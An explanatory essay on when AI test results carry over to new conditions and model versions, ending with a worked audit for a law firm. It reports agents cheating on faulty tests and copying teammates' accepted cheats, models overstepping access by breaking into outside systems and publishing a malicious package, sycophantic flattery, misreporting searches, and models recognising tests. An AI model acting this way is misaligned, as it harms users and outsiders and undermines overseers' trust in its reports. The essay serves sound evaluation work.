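The 32 comparisons are not independent confirmations, because each benchmark's questions appear in eight of them and each model appears in four. If one benchmark's questions were unusually easy to disturb, all eight of its figures would be too high. Four of the eight models also come from OpenAI.

The average is good enough for estimating how many of 10,000 questions a model will get right inside long documents. Someone who relies on a single answer because the model got that question right in a test also needs an auxiliary predicate that marks the questions at risk, and Zhang and colleagues found no good one. Different models mostly lost accuracy on different questions, and accuracy was no more likely to change on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. It was somewhat more likely to change on questions where a model's answers already varied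 without the extra text, but it could rise or fall.

The length of the passage also affected which questions changed. For GPT-5.4, the changes with ten tokens of made-up words (a token is a word or part of one) were almost uncorrelated with those at 10,000 tokens. A tester who tried only short passages would learn little about which questions the model would do worse on with a long one.

### Instructions, tools and effort

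Models' performance is more stable when they reason before answering. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its average item-level change on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 points to 1.3, and its loss on the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4. A little reasoning also helped GPT-5.4 considerably, but raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce its worst losses further.

More effort doesn't improve every kind of behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a weak tendency for models to exploit flaws in a task more often at higher effort, with large differences between models. A developer who raises the effort setting after testing therefore needs to repeat the safety tests as well as the capability tests.

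The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures describe the model correctly, but the second is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer with good automatic checks can often do this, but a patient with ten different diagnoses can't.

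Failure under weak conditions therefore doesn't show that a capability is absent, just as a rod that has never bent may still be flexible if nobody has pressed it hard enough. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. It measures how well models can tell records of tests from records of real use. Earlier researchers had asked every model the same five questions, which were chosen for GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues instead chose questions for each model from a list of 20, which raised the measured ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. One question that suited five of six models worked no better than guessing with GPT-5.4. A tester who had used only that question would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the two kinds of record apart.

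A tester can't try every set of conditions, so she can't prove that a model lacks an ability. She can only report how hard she tried to bring it out. But if she calls the conditions unsuitable whenever the model fails, her claim that it has the ability becomes circular. To avoid this, she has to describe the suitable conditions in manifest terms before the test, as the metallurgist did.

The right test conditions depend on what she wants to know. If she wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon, she should give it good tools and many attempts, because a determined user would do the same. If she wants to know how it will do in an office, she should use the instructions the staff will write, even if better ones exist.

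### Other agents

A rod doesn't bend more easily because the rods beside it have bent, but AI agents increasingly work in groups and read one another's output, so one agent's behavior could affect another's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and failed every correct program. The instructions forbade agents to cheat to pass a test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Of the agents that worked alone, all built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated.

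Vaid then put agents built on the same model into teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a file containing its teammates' programs from the previous round. An automatic check had labeled a program as accepted if it passed the tests, even by cheating. Of the agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that could see only honest work.

A tester who had studied only single agents might have projected "rarely cheats" to teams. Her results would have fit "rarely cheats unless it sees cheating accepted" equally well, and a thousand more single-agent runs would not have distinguished between the two predicates.

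Other experiments helped identify the cause. In the first round of the team experiment, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Single agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. So one line of instructions can have a large effect without a teammate's example. Examples also had an effect, even when a reviewer had rejected them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

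The 94% figure is for one model. Claude Opus 5.5, made by the AI company Anthropic, never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. For GPT-5.6 Terra, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58%. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the 17 experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, though not in the team experiment described above. The results also varied by problem. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on one problem, but on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The experiments therefore show that a model that behaves well alone may not do so in a team, but they don't measure how often teams cheat in other kinds of work.

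### Tests and ordinary use

All these results come from tests, and a model may answer differently when there are signs that it is being tested, as with the refused requests for forged prescriptions. Models can now recognize such signs very well. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge which records of its own conversations came from tests and which came from real users. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. Li and colleagues found lower but still substantial ability in 12 models, which scored from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

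In both studies the researchers asked the models directly whether they were being tested. Models raise that possibility much less often on their own. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, examined written reasoning on hazardous tasks. The reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of runs with a single response, and in 6% of runs in which the model kept acting and observing the results. These figures may be too low, since a model can recognize a test without writing that it has.

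The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In SayDo, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs with signs of suspicion and 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, or obviously dangerous tasks could have made it both suspicious and careful. Experiments that add or remove the suspicion are better evidence, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that written remarks about being tested had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. But Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests.

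With results this mixed, an evaluator can't apply a standard correction to a test score. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

Suspicion is a problem for the projection only if it is more common in tests than in use. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute made this point in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They collected records of their colleagues' real work with a coding agent to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial surroundings. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar comparison and reports that Beam, a new model, mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in real traffic. The exception was a test made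 up of attempts to trick it into breaking its rules.

#### Building tests from real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to remove the difference between test and use. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. A new model wrote the next response, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic. On three measures of test recognition, the rates in the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones, far closer than the rates in ordinary alignment tests.

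Predicted and actual rates of misbehavior correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehavior that involve disallowed content, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests made from prompts that had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, and many of the rates had hardly changed.

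The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They then had GPT-5.4 respond to its own real conversations in the simulated setting. Most of the error remained, so it came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. A tester's prediction can therefore be badly wrong because of the tools, even when the model, task and conversation are right.

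### Exercises that reached real systems

Testers usually worry that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested, but it may also behave worse because it treats the consequences as unreal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a serious example, four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

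In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. The model's reasoning during the incident clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. Anthropic concluded that the reasoning was biased toward continuing the task, and no longer accepts its earlier explanation that the models simply believed they were in a simulation.

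Anthropic then replayed parts of the incidents with small changes to see what the behavior depended on. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to write that it might be real, but no less likely to continue. It stopped trying to publish the package by the original route only when it received an unambiguous message that the system was live.

In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it continued engaging with the company's system about 69% of the time. The rate was about 67% when testers added a domain registration record, which lists who owns a web address, showing that the business was several years old. But a notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. A tester who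 varied only the evidence that the company was real would have missed the effect of forbidding access, which mattered most for this model.

The timing of an instruction also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task came immediately before the next action, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A test with short exchanges could therefore have suggested that the model reliably respects such limits, although the runs in the incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

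Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. It has since built such exercises, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. This figure is hard to extend to real systems because, in every run with severe harm, the model's reasoning treated at least some of the situation as fake, and this time it was right. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often real work creates such conditions.

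### Varying the conditions and sampling them

A tester who wants to extend a result to a new setting can change one condition at a time while keeping the items the same. If the answers stay the same when she changes the database, she has some reason not to limit her claim to the original database. This method also lets her study situations that rarely arise in practice. But she can vary only the conditions she has thought of, and she can't try all their combinations, since ten conditions with two values each already make 1,024 settings.

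Combinations of conditions can matter a great deal. Vaid had an honest teammate post a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat they saw had no label, but 82% cheated when a label in the file marked it as accepted. Someone who had tested the warning only with unlabeled cheats would have relied on it far too much.

She can instead draw cases at random from the setting in which people will use the model. The sample then includes conditions nobody thought of, about as often as they occur, and the 3/n bound covers the setting as well as the tasks. But the sample is unlikely to include rare conditions. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The sample also goes out of date as users find new things to do with the model, and she can't tell from the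 sample alone which conditions the good results depended on.

Some settings are too dangerous to sample directly. Williams and colleagues point out that an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding work inside OpenAI, they had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original record of the work, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. A judge asked to pick the real continuation from a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Without these aids, it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time.

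Random sampling would almost certainly have missed the conditions behind the security incidents. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as severe. A tester could have created those conditions deliberately in an isolated copy of the exercise, but only if she had thought of them first.

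## Extending a score to untested model versions

A firm might finish its trial of 100 jobs in March, adopt the model, and learn in May that the developer has updated it without changing its name. How far the trial still applies depends on what the developer changed, and the firm can't tell that from the name.

In Goodman's terms, the March and May builds are like different temporal segments of a rod. People extend a test result from noon to three o'clock because they know that steel changes little in an afternoon, and a tester needs similar knowledge to extend a score from the March build to the May build. The builds' shared name doesn't provide it, just as being made on the same day of the week doesn't show that rods 1 and 10 will behave alike. Reynolds warns that product names and version families don't establish continuity. Two builds that share training data may have related scores and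 still behave differently.

Later behavior is easier to predict for models than for rods in one respect: metal fatigues, but a developer can store an exact copy of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and check that none of them has changed. If the same weights run on the same software with the same instructions, a test from March predicts behavior in May as well as it did in April. "Has the same weights and runs on the same software" is therefore an excellent auxiliary predicate, but it is seldom true of a model for long.

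### Four kinds of change

A developer can change a model in four main ways while keeping its name, or at least its family name.

| Change | What the two builds share | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| A new training run | The developer, and often much of the data and method | Every weight |
| Further training of the same model | The weights from which the new training started | Whatever the new training rewards, and other behavior that shifts with it |
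| A smaller or compressed copy | Most answers on the cases that the developer used to make or check the copy | Answers on other cases |
| New serving software | Every weight | The text that those weights produce |

Developers usually make a smaller copy by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. They can also compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits. Serving software runs a model on a company's computers and delivers its answers to users.

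It is reasonable to start by assuming that old results carry over best when only the software has changed and worst after a new training run, but some well-documented failures came from changes that looked minor.

### Further training: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model had been trained further but kept the same name. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

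According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had tested the build on mathematics, coding and chat. Its experts had talked to the model, and a small number of users had tried it. The scores generally looked good, and the users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. Some of the experts felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

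The results fit "behaves like the old build" and "behaves like the old build except that it flatters far more" about equally well. The user trial may have favored the wrong build, because people tend to like agreeable answers. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. The training and the trial could therefore have shared a bias, in which case a larger trial would not have helped.

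OpenAI had tested several changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. It initially judged that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once combined. So good evidence about each change in a new model version doesn't necessarily apply to the version as a whole.

The company solved the immediate problem by restoring the previous build, which took about 24 hours. Everything people had learned about that build then applied again. A customer can return to an old build only if the supplier still offers it.

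### The same weights with different software

In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Willison (2025) points out that Anthropic has previously said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. A customer who checks the number can therefore rule out new training. But in late August 2025, a faulty upgrade of the serving software made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours while the version number stayed the same.

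This was one of several overlapping problems that summer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults. One sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, including 16% of those made in the worst hour. Another corrupted the output of servers that used one type of chip. The third came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips, and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

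Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that the corrupted servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters. In the compiler case, parts of the software worked at different numerical precision and so identified different tokens as the most probable. Sometimes the most probable token was dropped altogether. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

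The service a tester used also mattered. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Google's cloud service, the same fault affected less than 0.0004% of requests. Someone who tested Sonnet 4 on Google's service would have found nothing wrong and been right about that service, but the result didn't extend to Claude Code.

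Anthropic's own tests missed the problem partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison 2025, *Anthropic*). Averaging would have made it even harder to see. Suppose the model's score is 10 percentage points lower on misrouted requests. With 16% of requests misrouted, its overall score falls by 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points. When the fault began, it affected only 0.8% of requests, which would lower the score by 0.08 points, far too little for any ordinary benchmark to detect. Users sent to the wrong server would still get the full 10-point drop, and their next messages tended to go to the same server. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

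A different set of changes affected Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three of them:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits.
- On March 26 it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the model lost track of why it had taken earlier steps.
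- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more.

Several weeks of tests had shown no visible loss from the last change. When Anthropic later removed instructions one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

None of these changes affected customers who connected their own programs directly to the models. A tester who connected that way would have correctly reported that the models were the same, because Anthropic had changed only the setting. But a programmer who sees a single model name on the screen can't easily tell a change in the setting from a change in the model, so she needs to test the product she uses.

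### Gains and losses between versions

Newer versions usually score higher on average. But a higher average is compatible with losing a good deal that the old version could do. Suppose the old build solves a share a of some items and the new build solves a share b of the same items. Call the share that the old build solved and the new one fails ℓ, for losses. Lost items all lie among those the old build solved and among those the new build fails, so:

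max(0, a − b) ≤ ℓ ≤ min(a, 1 − b)

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the test of computer use, up from 65.7% for the previous model. The share of tasks that the old model solved and the new one fails could be anywhere from zero to 27.4%, which is the new model's entire failure rate. If success on the new model were unrelated to success on the old one, that share would be 0.657 × 0.274, or about 18%. The real figure is probably lower, because the same tasks tend to be easy for different models, but it can't be calculated from the two averages.

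To measure losses, a tester has to run both builds on the same items and allow for chance. If a build solves an item on 80% of its runs, two runs of that build will show an apparent loss, a success followed by a failure, 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time. The tester can run the old build twice, count the apparent losses between the two runs, and see whether the new build has more.

Testing both builds on the same items greatly reduces the number of items needed. Suppose the true score falls from 80% to 77%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. With separate random items for each build, she needs about 2,900 items per build. With the same items for both, she needs about 600 if the new build fails 5% of the items that the old one passed and passes 2% that the old one failed, where both percentages are shares of all items. But she must still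 be able to run the old build or have its result on each item. Customers who can't run the old build and have only the developer's published averages therefore need the larger number of items.

The previous model's rates of misbehavior predicted GPT-5.4's at least as well overall as the simulation by Williams and colleagues did. This is some good evidence that neighboring versions behave similarly, so the last version can be a decent guide to the next for common kinds of behavior.

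A trend line across earlier versions is a less reliable guide to when the pattern will break. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times in the year before April 2025, and it expected the April update to be fairly subtle. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code before each new release because each model behaves slightly differently, and it found Opus 4.7 noticeably wordier than Opus 4.6. Even a trend line that correctly predicts the next version's average doesn't show which items that version will start getting wrong.

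Models that share a family name can also behave very differently. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security startup Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Someone who had tested only Neon and concluded that Gemini models rarely cheat would have been wrong about Flash.

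The two figures fit "newer Gemini models cheat less" and "larger Gemini models cheat less" equally well, because Flash is both the smaller model and the one from the earlier generation. Testing a small model from the newer generation could separate these explanations. If it cheated in about 10% of runs, generation would explain most of the gap, and if it cheated in about 60%, size would.

### Rules that let results carry over

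Regulators and developers have had to decide when an earlier model's test result can be used for a new model. The most explicit rule is in the European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which the European Commission describes as small in number.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, such as help with cyberattacks. The developer then doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the report it would otherwise send to the EU's AI Office at least every six months for its most capable models.

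The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have completed the chapter's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about how it works, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- **Scenarios.** The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to come about.
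- **Scores.** On up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk, all of the model's scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially increase the risk.
- **Differences.** The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safety measures that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

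The condition on scores supplies a real auxiliary predicate, because a tester can measure the scores before anybody uses the new model, and they may turn out too high to meet it. The tester also has good reason to project from the scores when the risk depends on the model's ability. For example, a model that knows less virology than its predecessor is unlikely to help someone build a biological weapon more than its predecessor would.

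The case is weaker for risks that depend on how a model tends to behave. The April build of GPT-4o did well on capability tests while its manner got worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash powered one of the weaker agents on the physics problems, yet it cheats far more than Gemini 4 Neon. A lower capability score is therefore poor evidence that a model will follow rules. The allowance for minor increases is also a problem, because a developer who uses it must already have decided that the increase adds no material risk, and the scores were supposed to help with that decision.

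The conditions on scenarios and differences depend mainly on what the developer foresees and knows. A developer that has never tested for cheating won't know of any difference in cheating between two models. In that case, the rule comes close to merely asserting that the models are of the same kind, which on Goodman's view settles very little. The conditions can still rule models out, since one known and serious difference ends the exemption, but they can't establish that two models are alike. The developer also has to justify its claim in writing and leave a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty about the scores and differences.

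Requiring a reference model to have its own full assessment helps prevent gradual drift. If a developer could compare each build with the one before, ten increases of one point each might pass where a single increase of ten points would not. However, models from before July 2025 can serve as references without that assessment. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has up to six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

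#### Triggers for a new test

The same chapter lists events that should make a developer update its report on a model. They include further training, new tools or more computing power, if these materially change what the model can do or tends to do. A developer that makes such a change deliberately has to complete the full assessment before releasing it.

"Materially" is hard to apply, because someone has to test the new build to find out whether it has changed materially. OpenAI, for example, mistakenly thought its April update was subtle. The chapter partly solves this by also requiring lighter tests at points the developer fixes in advance, such as after a set time or amount of training. These triggers are manifest, meaning that a developer can observe them without judging how the model has changed.

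Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, models within its scope go through automated tests before deployment. The company treats the capabilities it finds in a single round of testing as a lower bound, because better tools and methods may bring out more later. It is sensible to treat a model's results as a lower bound for its successor too. If the old version could do something dangerous, it is prudent to assume that the next one can as well, but the old version's failure to do it is weak evidence that the next one is safe. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a model's risks may no longer hold.

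In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it would publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. A note to the recommendations for the whole industry in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that a developer would not need a new analysis for each release.

Whether that is wise depends on how the developer defines the category. Anyone can check whether a new build fits the definition "all models that score below 40% on these tests of laboratory skill", and experience could show that the definition is a bad one. "All models in this product family" would have put Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash together.

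### Retesting every build or assuming continuity

Thorough testing is slow. The European chapter gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so testing each for that long, one after another, would have taken 100 business days, or about 40% of a working year. Teams can work in parallel, but they would then have less time for models that are new in more important ways.

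Delay can also do harm, since many updates repair faults. When OpenAI saw how the new GPT-4o was behaving, it first changed the model's instructions, late on a Sunday night. Waiting 20 business days to test that change would have left users with the worse model for a month.

One reason to retest is that every user of a faulty build gets the same fault, and the developer may take a long time to notice it. Anthropic's routing error began on August 5, 2025, and the company corrected the routing on September 4. The bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the company's own staff using the product. In both cases, an explicit assumption of continuity would have been wrong, and the developer did not know there was anything to reconsider.

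A rough calculation shows when a retest is worth its price. Let q be the chance that the update has caused a serious problem, d the chance that the test would detect it, L the loss that detecting it would prevent, and c the cost of the test. The retest pays for itself if:

q × d × L > c

If a test costs $50,000, has a 50% chance (d) of detecting a problem that exists, and could prevent a loss of $10 million, it is worth running whenever the chance of a problem is above 1%. For sycophancy in GPT-4o, d was close to zero because no required test measured it, so repeating the same tests on every build would have cost a good deal and still missed the problem.

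A mixed policy seems better than either extreme. A developer can run a cheap, fixed set of tests on every change, including changes to instructions and serving software, and compare the results item by item with those of the previous build. The set should cover behavior as well as ability. The developer would run full tests if the results shifted, after any substantial new training, and after a fixed period regardless. For abilities that could help to kill many people, L is so large that full tests are worth their cost after almost any new training. Anthropic adopted part of this policy after the Claude Code problems. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and it gradually releases changes that might reduce quality.

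A customer has less information and needs a simpler policy. Reynolds proposes two ways to support a claim about a later period. One is a chronological holdout, which checks the claim against later results that weren't used to form it. The other is a trigger for retesting that the customer declares in advance. A firm that has scored several builds could predict the next one's score before measuring it. If its predictions keep coming true, it has some reason to rely on continuity between builds.

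But such a record grows slowly. Suppose that ten updates in a row have left the firm's results unchanged. Even if the updates were like random draws, the chance that the next one will cause a problem could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten updates in a row would cause no problems about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The firm should keep its 100 jobs from March and run them again whenever the supplier announces a change. That many jobs would reveal a large drop, but probably not one of three points. The firm should also run them every month or so without an announcement, because the supplier may not know that anything has changed.

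## Writing the claim down and judging whether it is supported

When a firm reruns its 100 jobs after an update, somebody has to decide whether the result is good enough. If nobody settled this beforehand, 94 acceptable jobs may look like a success to a manager who wants to keep the model and a failure to one who doesn't. Reynolds proposes a written procedure for such decisions, which he calls a projectibility audit. The evaluator uses the same terms to describe what she observed and what she wants to claim. She then lists the differences that could make the claim false and decides in advance which results would support or defeat it.

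### Two descriptions in the same five fields

Reynolds illustrates the audit with an invented law firm, and all its results are invented too. A group of employment lawyers in Ontario is considering an application that searches the firm's legal database and drafts one-page memos. The developer reports a high score in legal reasoning for the underlying model. The firm wants to use the application only to determine whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice a dismissed employee can reasonably expect. A lawyer would review every memo line by line.

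The audit uses five fields, which the evaluator fills in once for the source (what somebody observed) and once for the target.

| Field | Source: the developer's benchmark | Target: the firm's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tested object | One build of the model | The model build together with the database index, search settings, prompts, citation checker and lawyers' review |
| Population of cases | Questions written under the benchmark's rules, each supplied with the materials needed to answer it | Requests under Ontario law that ask one of the two questions and give the relevant facts and dates |
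| Conditions | The benchmark's prompt, tool settings and scorer | The firm's database and its written instructions for reviewers |
| Outcome | The answer matches a reference answer | The final memo contains a substantive defect |
| Period | The date of the evaluation | The next six months |

The phrase "legal tasks" fits both columns, even though they differ in all five rows. The population has to be stated as a rule for deciding which cases count, because no one can tell from a label like "legal tasks" whether the two sets of cases match. Goodman made the same objection to calling an untested rod flexible on the grounds that it is "of the same kind" as the rods that flexed.

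A capability claim such as "the model is good at legal reasoning" can't go in either column because it doesn't specify any cases, conditions or outcome. If the firm wants to rely on such a claim, Reynolds would have the firm write down the observable relation it needs, for example that models with higher scores produce fewer defective memos on requests like these.

Next the evaluator lists the defeaters, the differences between source and target that could make the claim false. The application has to find the law itself, whereas the benchmark supplied it. A search may return cases that look similar but are legally irrelevant. The firm may change the database or the instructions to reviewers. Each defeater corresponds to a rival predicate that somebody has a reason to take seriously, such as "produces sound memos unless irrelevant cases come up first", so the list excludes "produces sound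 memos except on Sundays". Reynolds draws the list from earlier failures and knowledge of the subject, and accepts that it may be incomplete.

For each defeater, the evaluator names an observation that would test it and someone who can make it. The developer knows which build it tested, but only the firm can sample its requests and watch its lawyers at work. If nobody can find out whether defects reach clients, a claim about harm to clients isn't ready for testing.

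The firm must also hold out some cases from anyone developing the prompts and scoring rules. The unit it holds out should match the claim. Testing a claim about new clients requires whole client files that the developers never saw, because two requests from one file may share most of their facts. Testing a claim about other offices requires cases from another office. Fifty drafts written for a single request show how much the drafts vary, but they are evidence about only that request.

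### The law firm's test

The firm develops its prompts on older files and tests the application on 400 later requests, 200 of each type, with no more than one from any client file. Before the application drafts anything, two lawyers independently list the authorities (cases and statutes) that each memo has to cite, so that they don't base the standard on what the application finds. The application then drafts each memo twice, once normally and once after the testers have put similar but irrelevant cases near the top of the search results. Different lawyers review the two versions.

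A memo has a substantive defect if a citation leads to nothing, if a cited passage doesn't support the statement attached to it, or if a listed authority is missing. The firm will tolerate defects in at most 3% of final memos. It will not tolerate any citation that leads to nothing, however good the other memos are. It fixes this rule before looking at the 400 requests:

- The claim is supported if the upper bound on the defect rate is below 3% and every citation in the final memos leads to a real source.
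- The claim is defeated if the lower bound is above 3% or if any citation leads to nothing.
- Otherwise the claim is unresolved.

| Claim | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | One-sided 95% bound | Citations leading to nothing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses, normal search | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | upper 2.35% | 0 | supported |
| Termination clauses, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | upper 3.11% | 0 | unresolved |
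| Reasonable notice, normal search | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | lower 5.90% | 2 | defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | lower 8.41% | 3 | defeated |
| A later build or database index | none tested | none tested | none | none tested | unresolved |

To calculate the bounds, we assume that every memo has the same chance p of a defect, independently of the others. The upper bound is the value of p at which so few defects would turn up only 5% of the time. For one defect in 200 memos, it solves:

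(1 − p)²⁰⁰ + 200p(1 − p)¹⁹⁹ = 0.05

The left side adds the chance of no defects to the chance of exactly one, and the solution is p ≈ 2.35%. With no defects, the same method gives the 3/n bound for random samples. The bound is called exact because it uses these probabilities instead of approximating them with a bell curve. It is one-sided because the whole 5% is used to test whether the rate could be as high as 3%.

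The claim is unresolved, although two defects in 200 memos is a rate of 1%. If the true rate were 3%, the firm would see two or fewer defects about 5.9% of the time, just over the 5% limit. It would see one or none about 1.6% of the time, which would have met the limit. Eight more memos without a defect would have brought the upper bound on the defect rate below 3%. But the firm can't keep adding memos until the claim passes, because each extra check is another chance to pass by luck. It should plan a new sample in advance.

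With 18 defects, we need to know how low the true rate could be. If the true rate were 5.90%, a test like this would find 18 or more defects only 5% of the time, and if it were 3%, less than once in ten thousand tests. The two citations that led to nothing would have defeated the claim anyway.

The rule is demanding. With 200 requests, a workflow whose true defect rate was 1% would get an upper bound below 3% only about 40% of the time. An "unresolved" result will therefore often mean the sample was too small, and the firm shouldn't treat it as a mild failure. The bounds may also be too narrow, since a careless reviewer could leave defects in many memos. Reynolds says a real study should allow for this if the same lawyers review many files.

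The lawyers' review removed 97% of the defects in the termination-clause drafts but only 65% of those in the reasonable-notice drafts. An average over both types could have hidden the difference. If nine in ten of the firm's requests concerned termination clauses, the overall defect rate would be 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.35%, which looks fine, but 9% of the reasonable-notice memos would still be defective.

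The claim about a later build remains unresolved for a different reason from the claim with two defects. The firm has no observations of a later build, so it has no rate to bound, and more tests of the current build wouldn't help. It can either authorize only the frozen version or declare which changes will trigger a new test.

Even the supported claim doesn't settle whether the firm should use the application. The partners have to compare the application with using no assistant, or one that only suggests searches, and consider lawyers' time and clients' confidentiality. The firm also chose the 3% tolerance.

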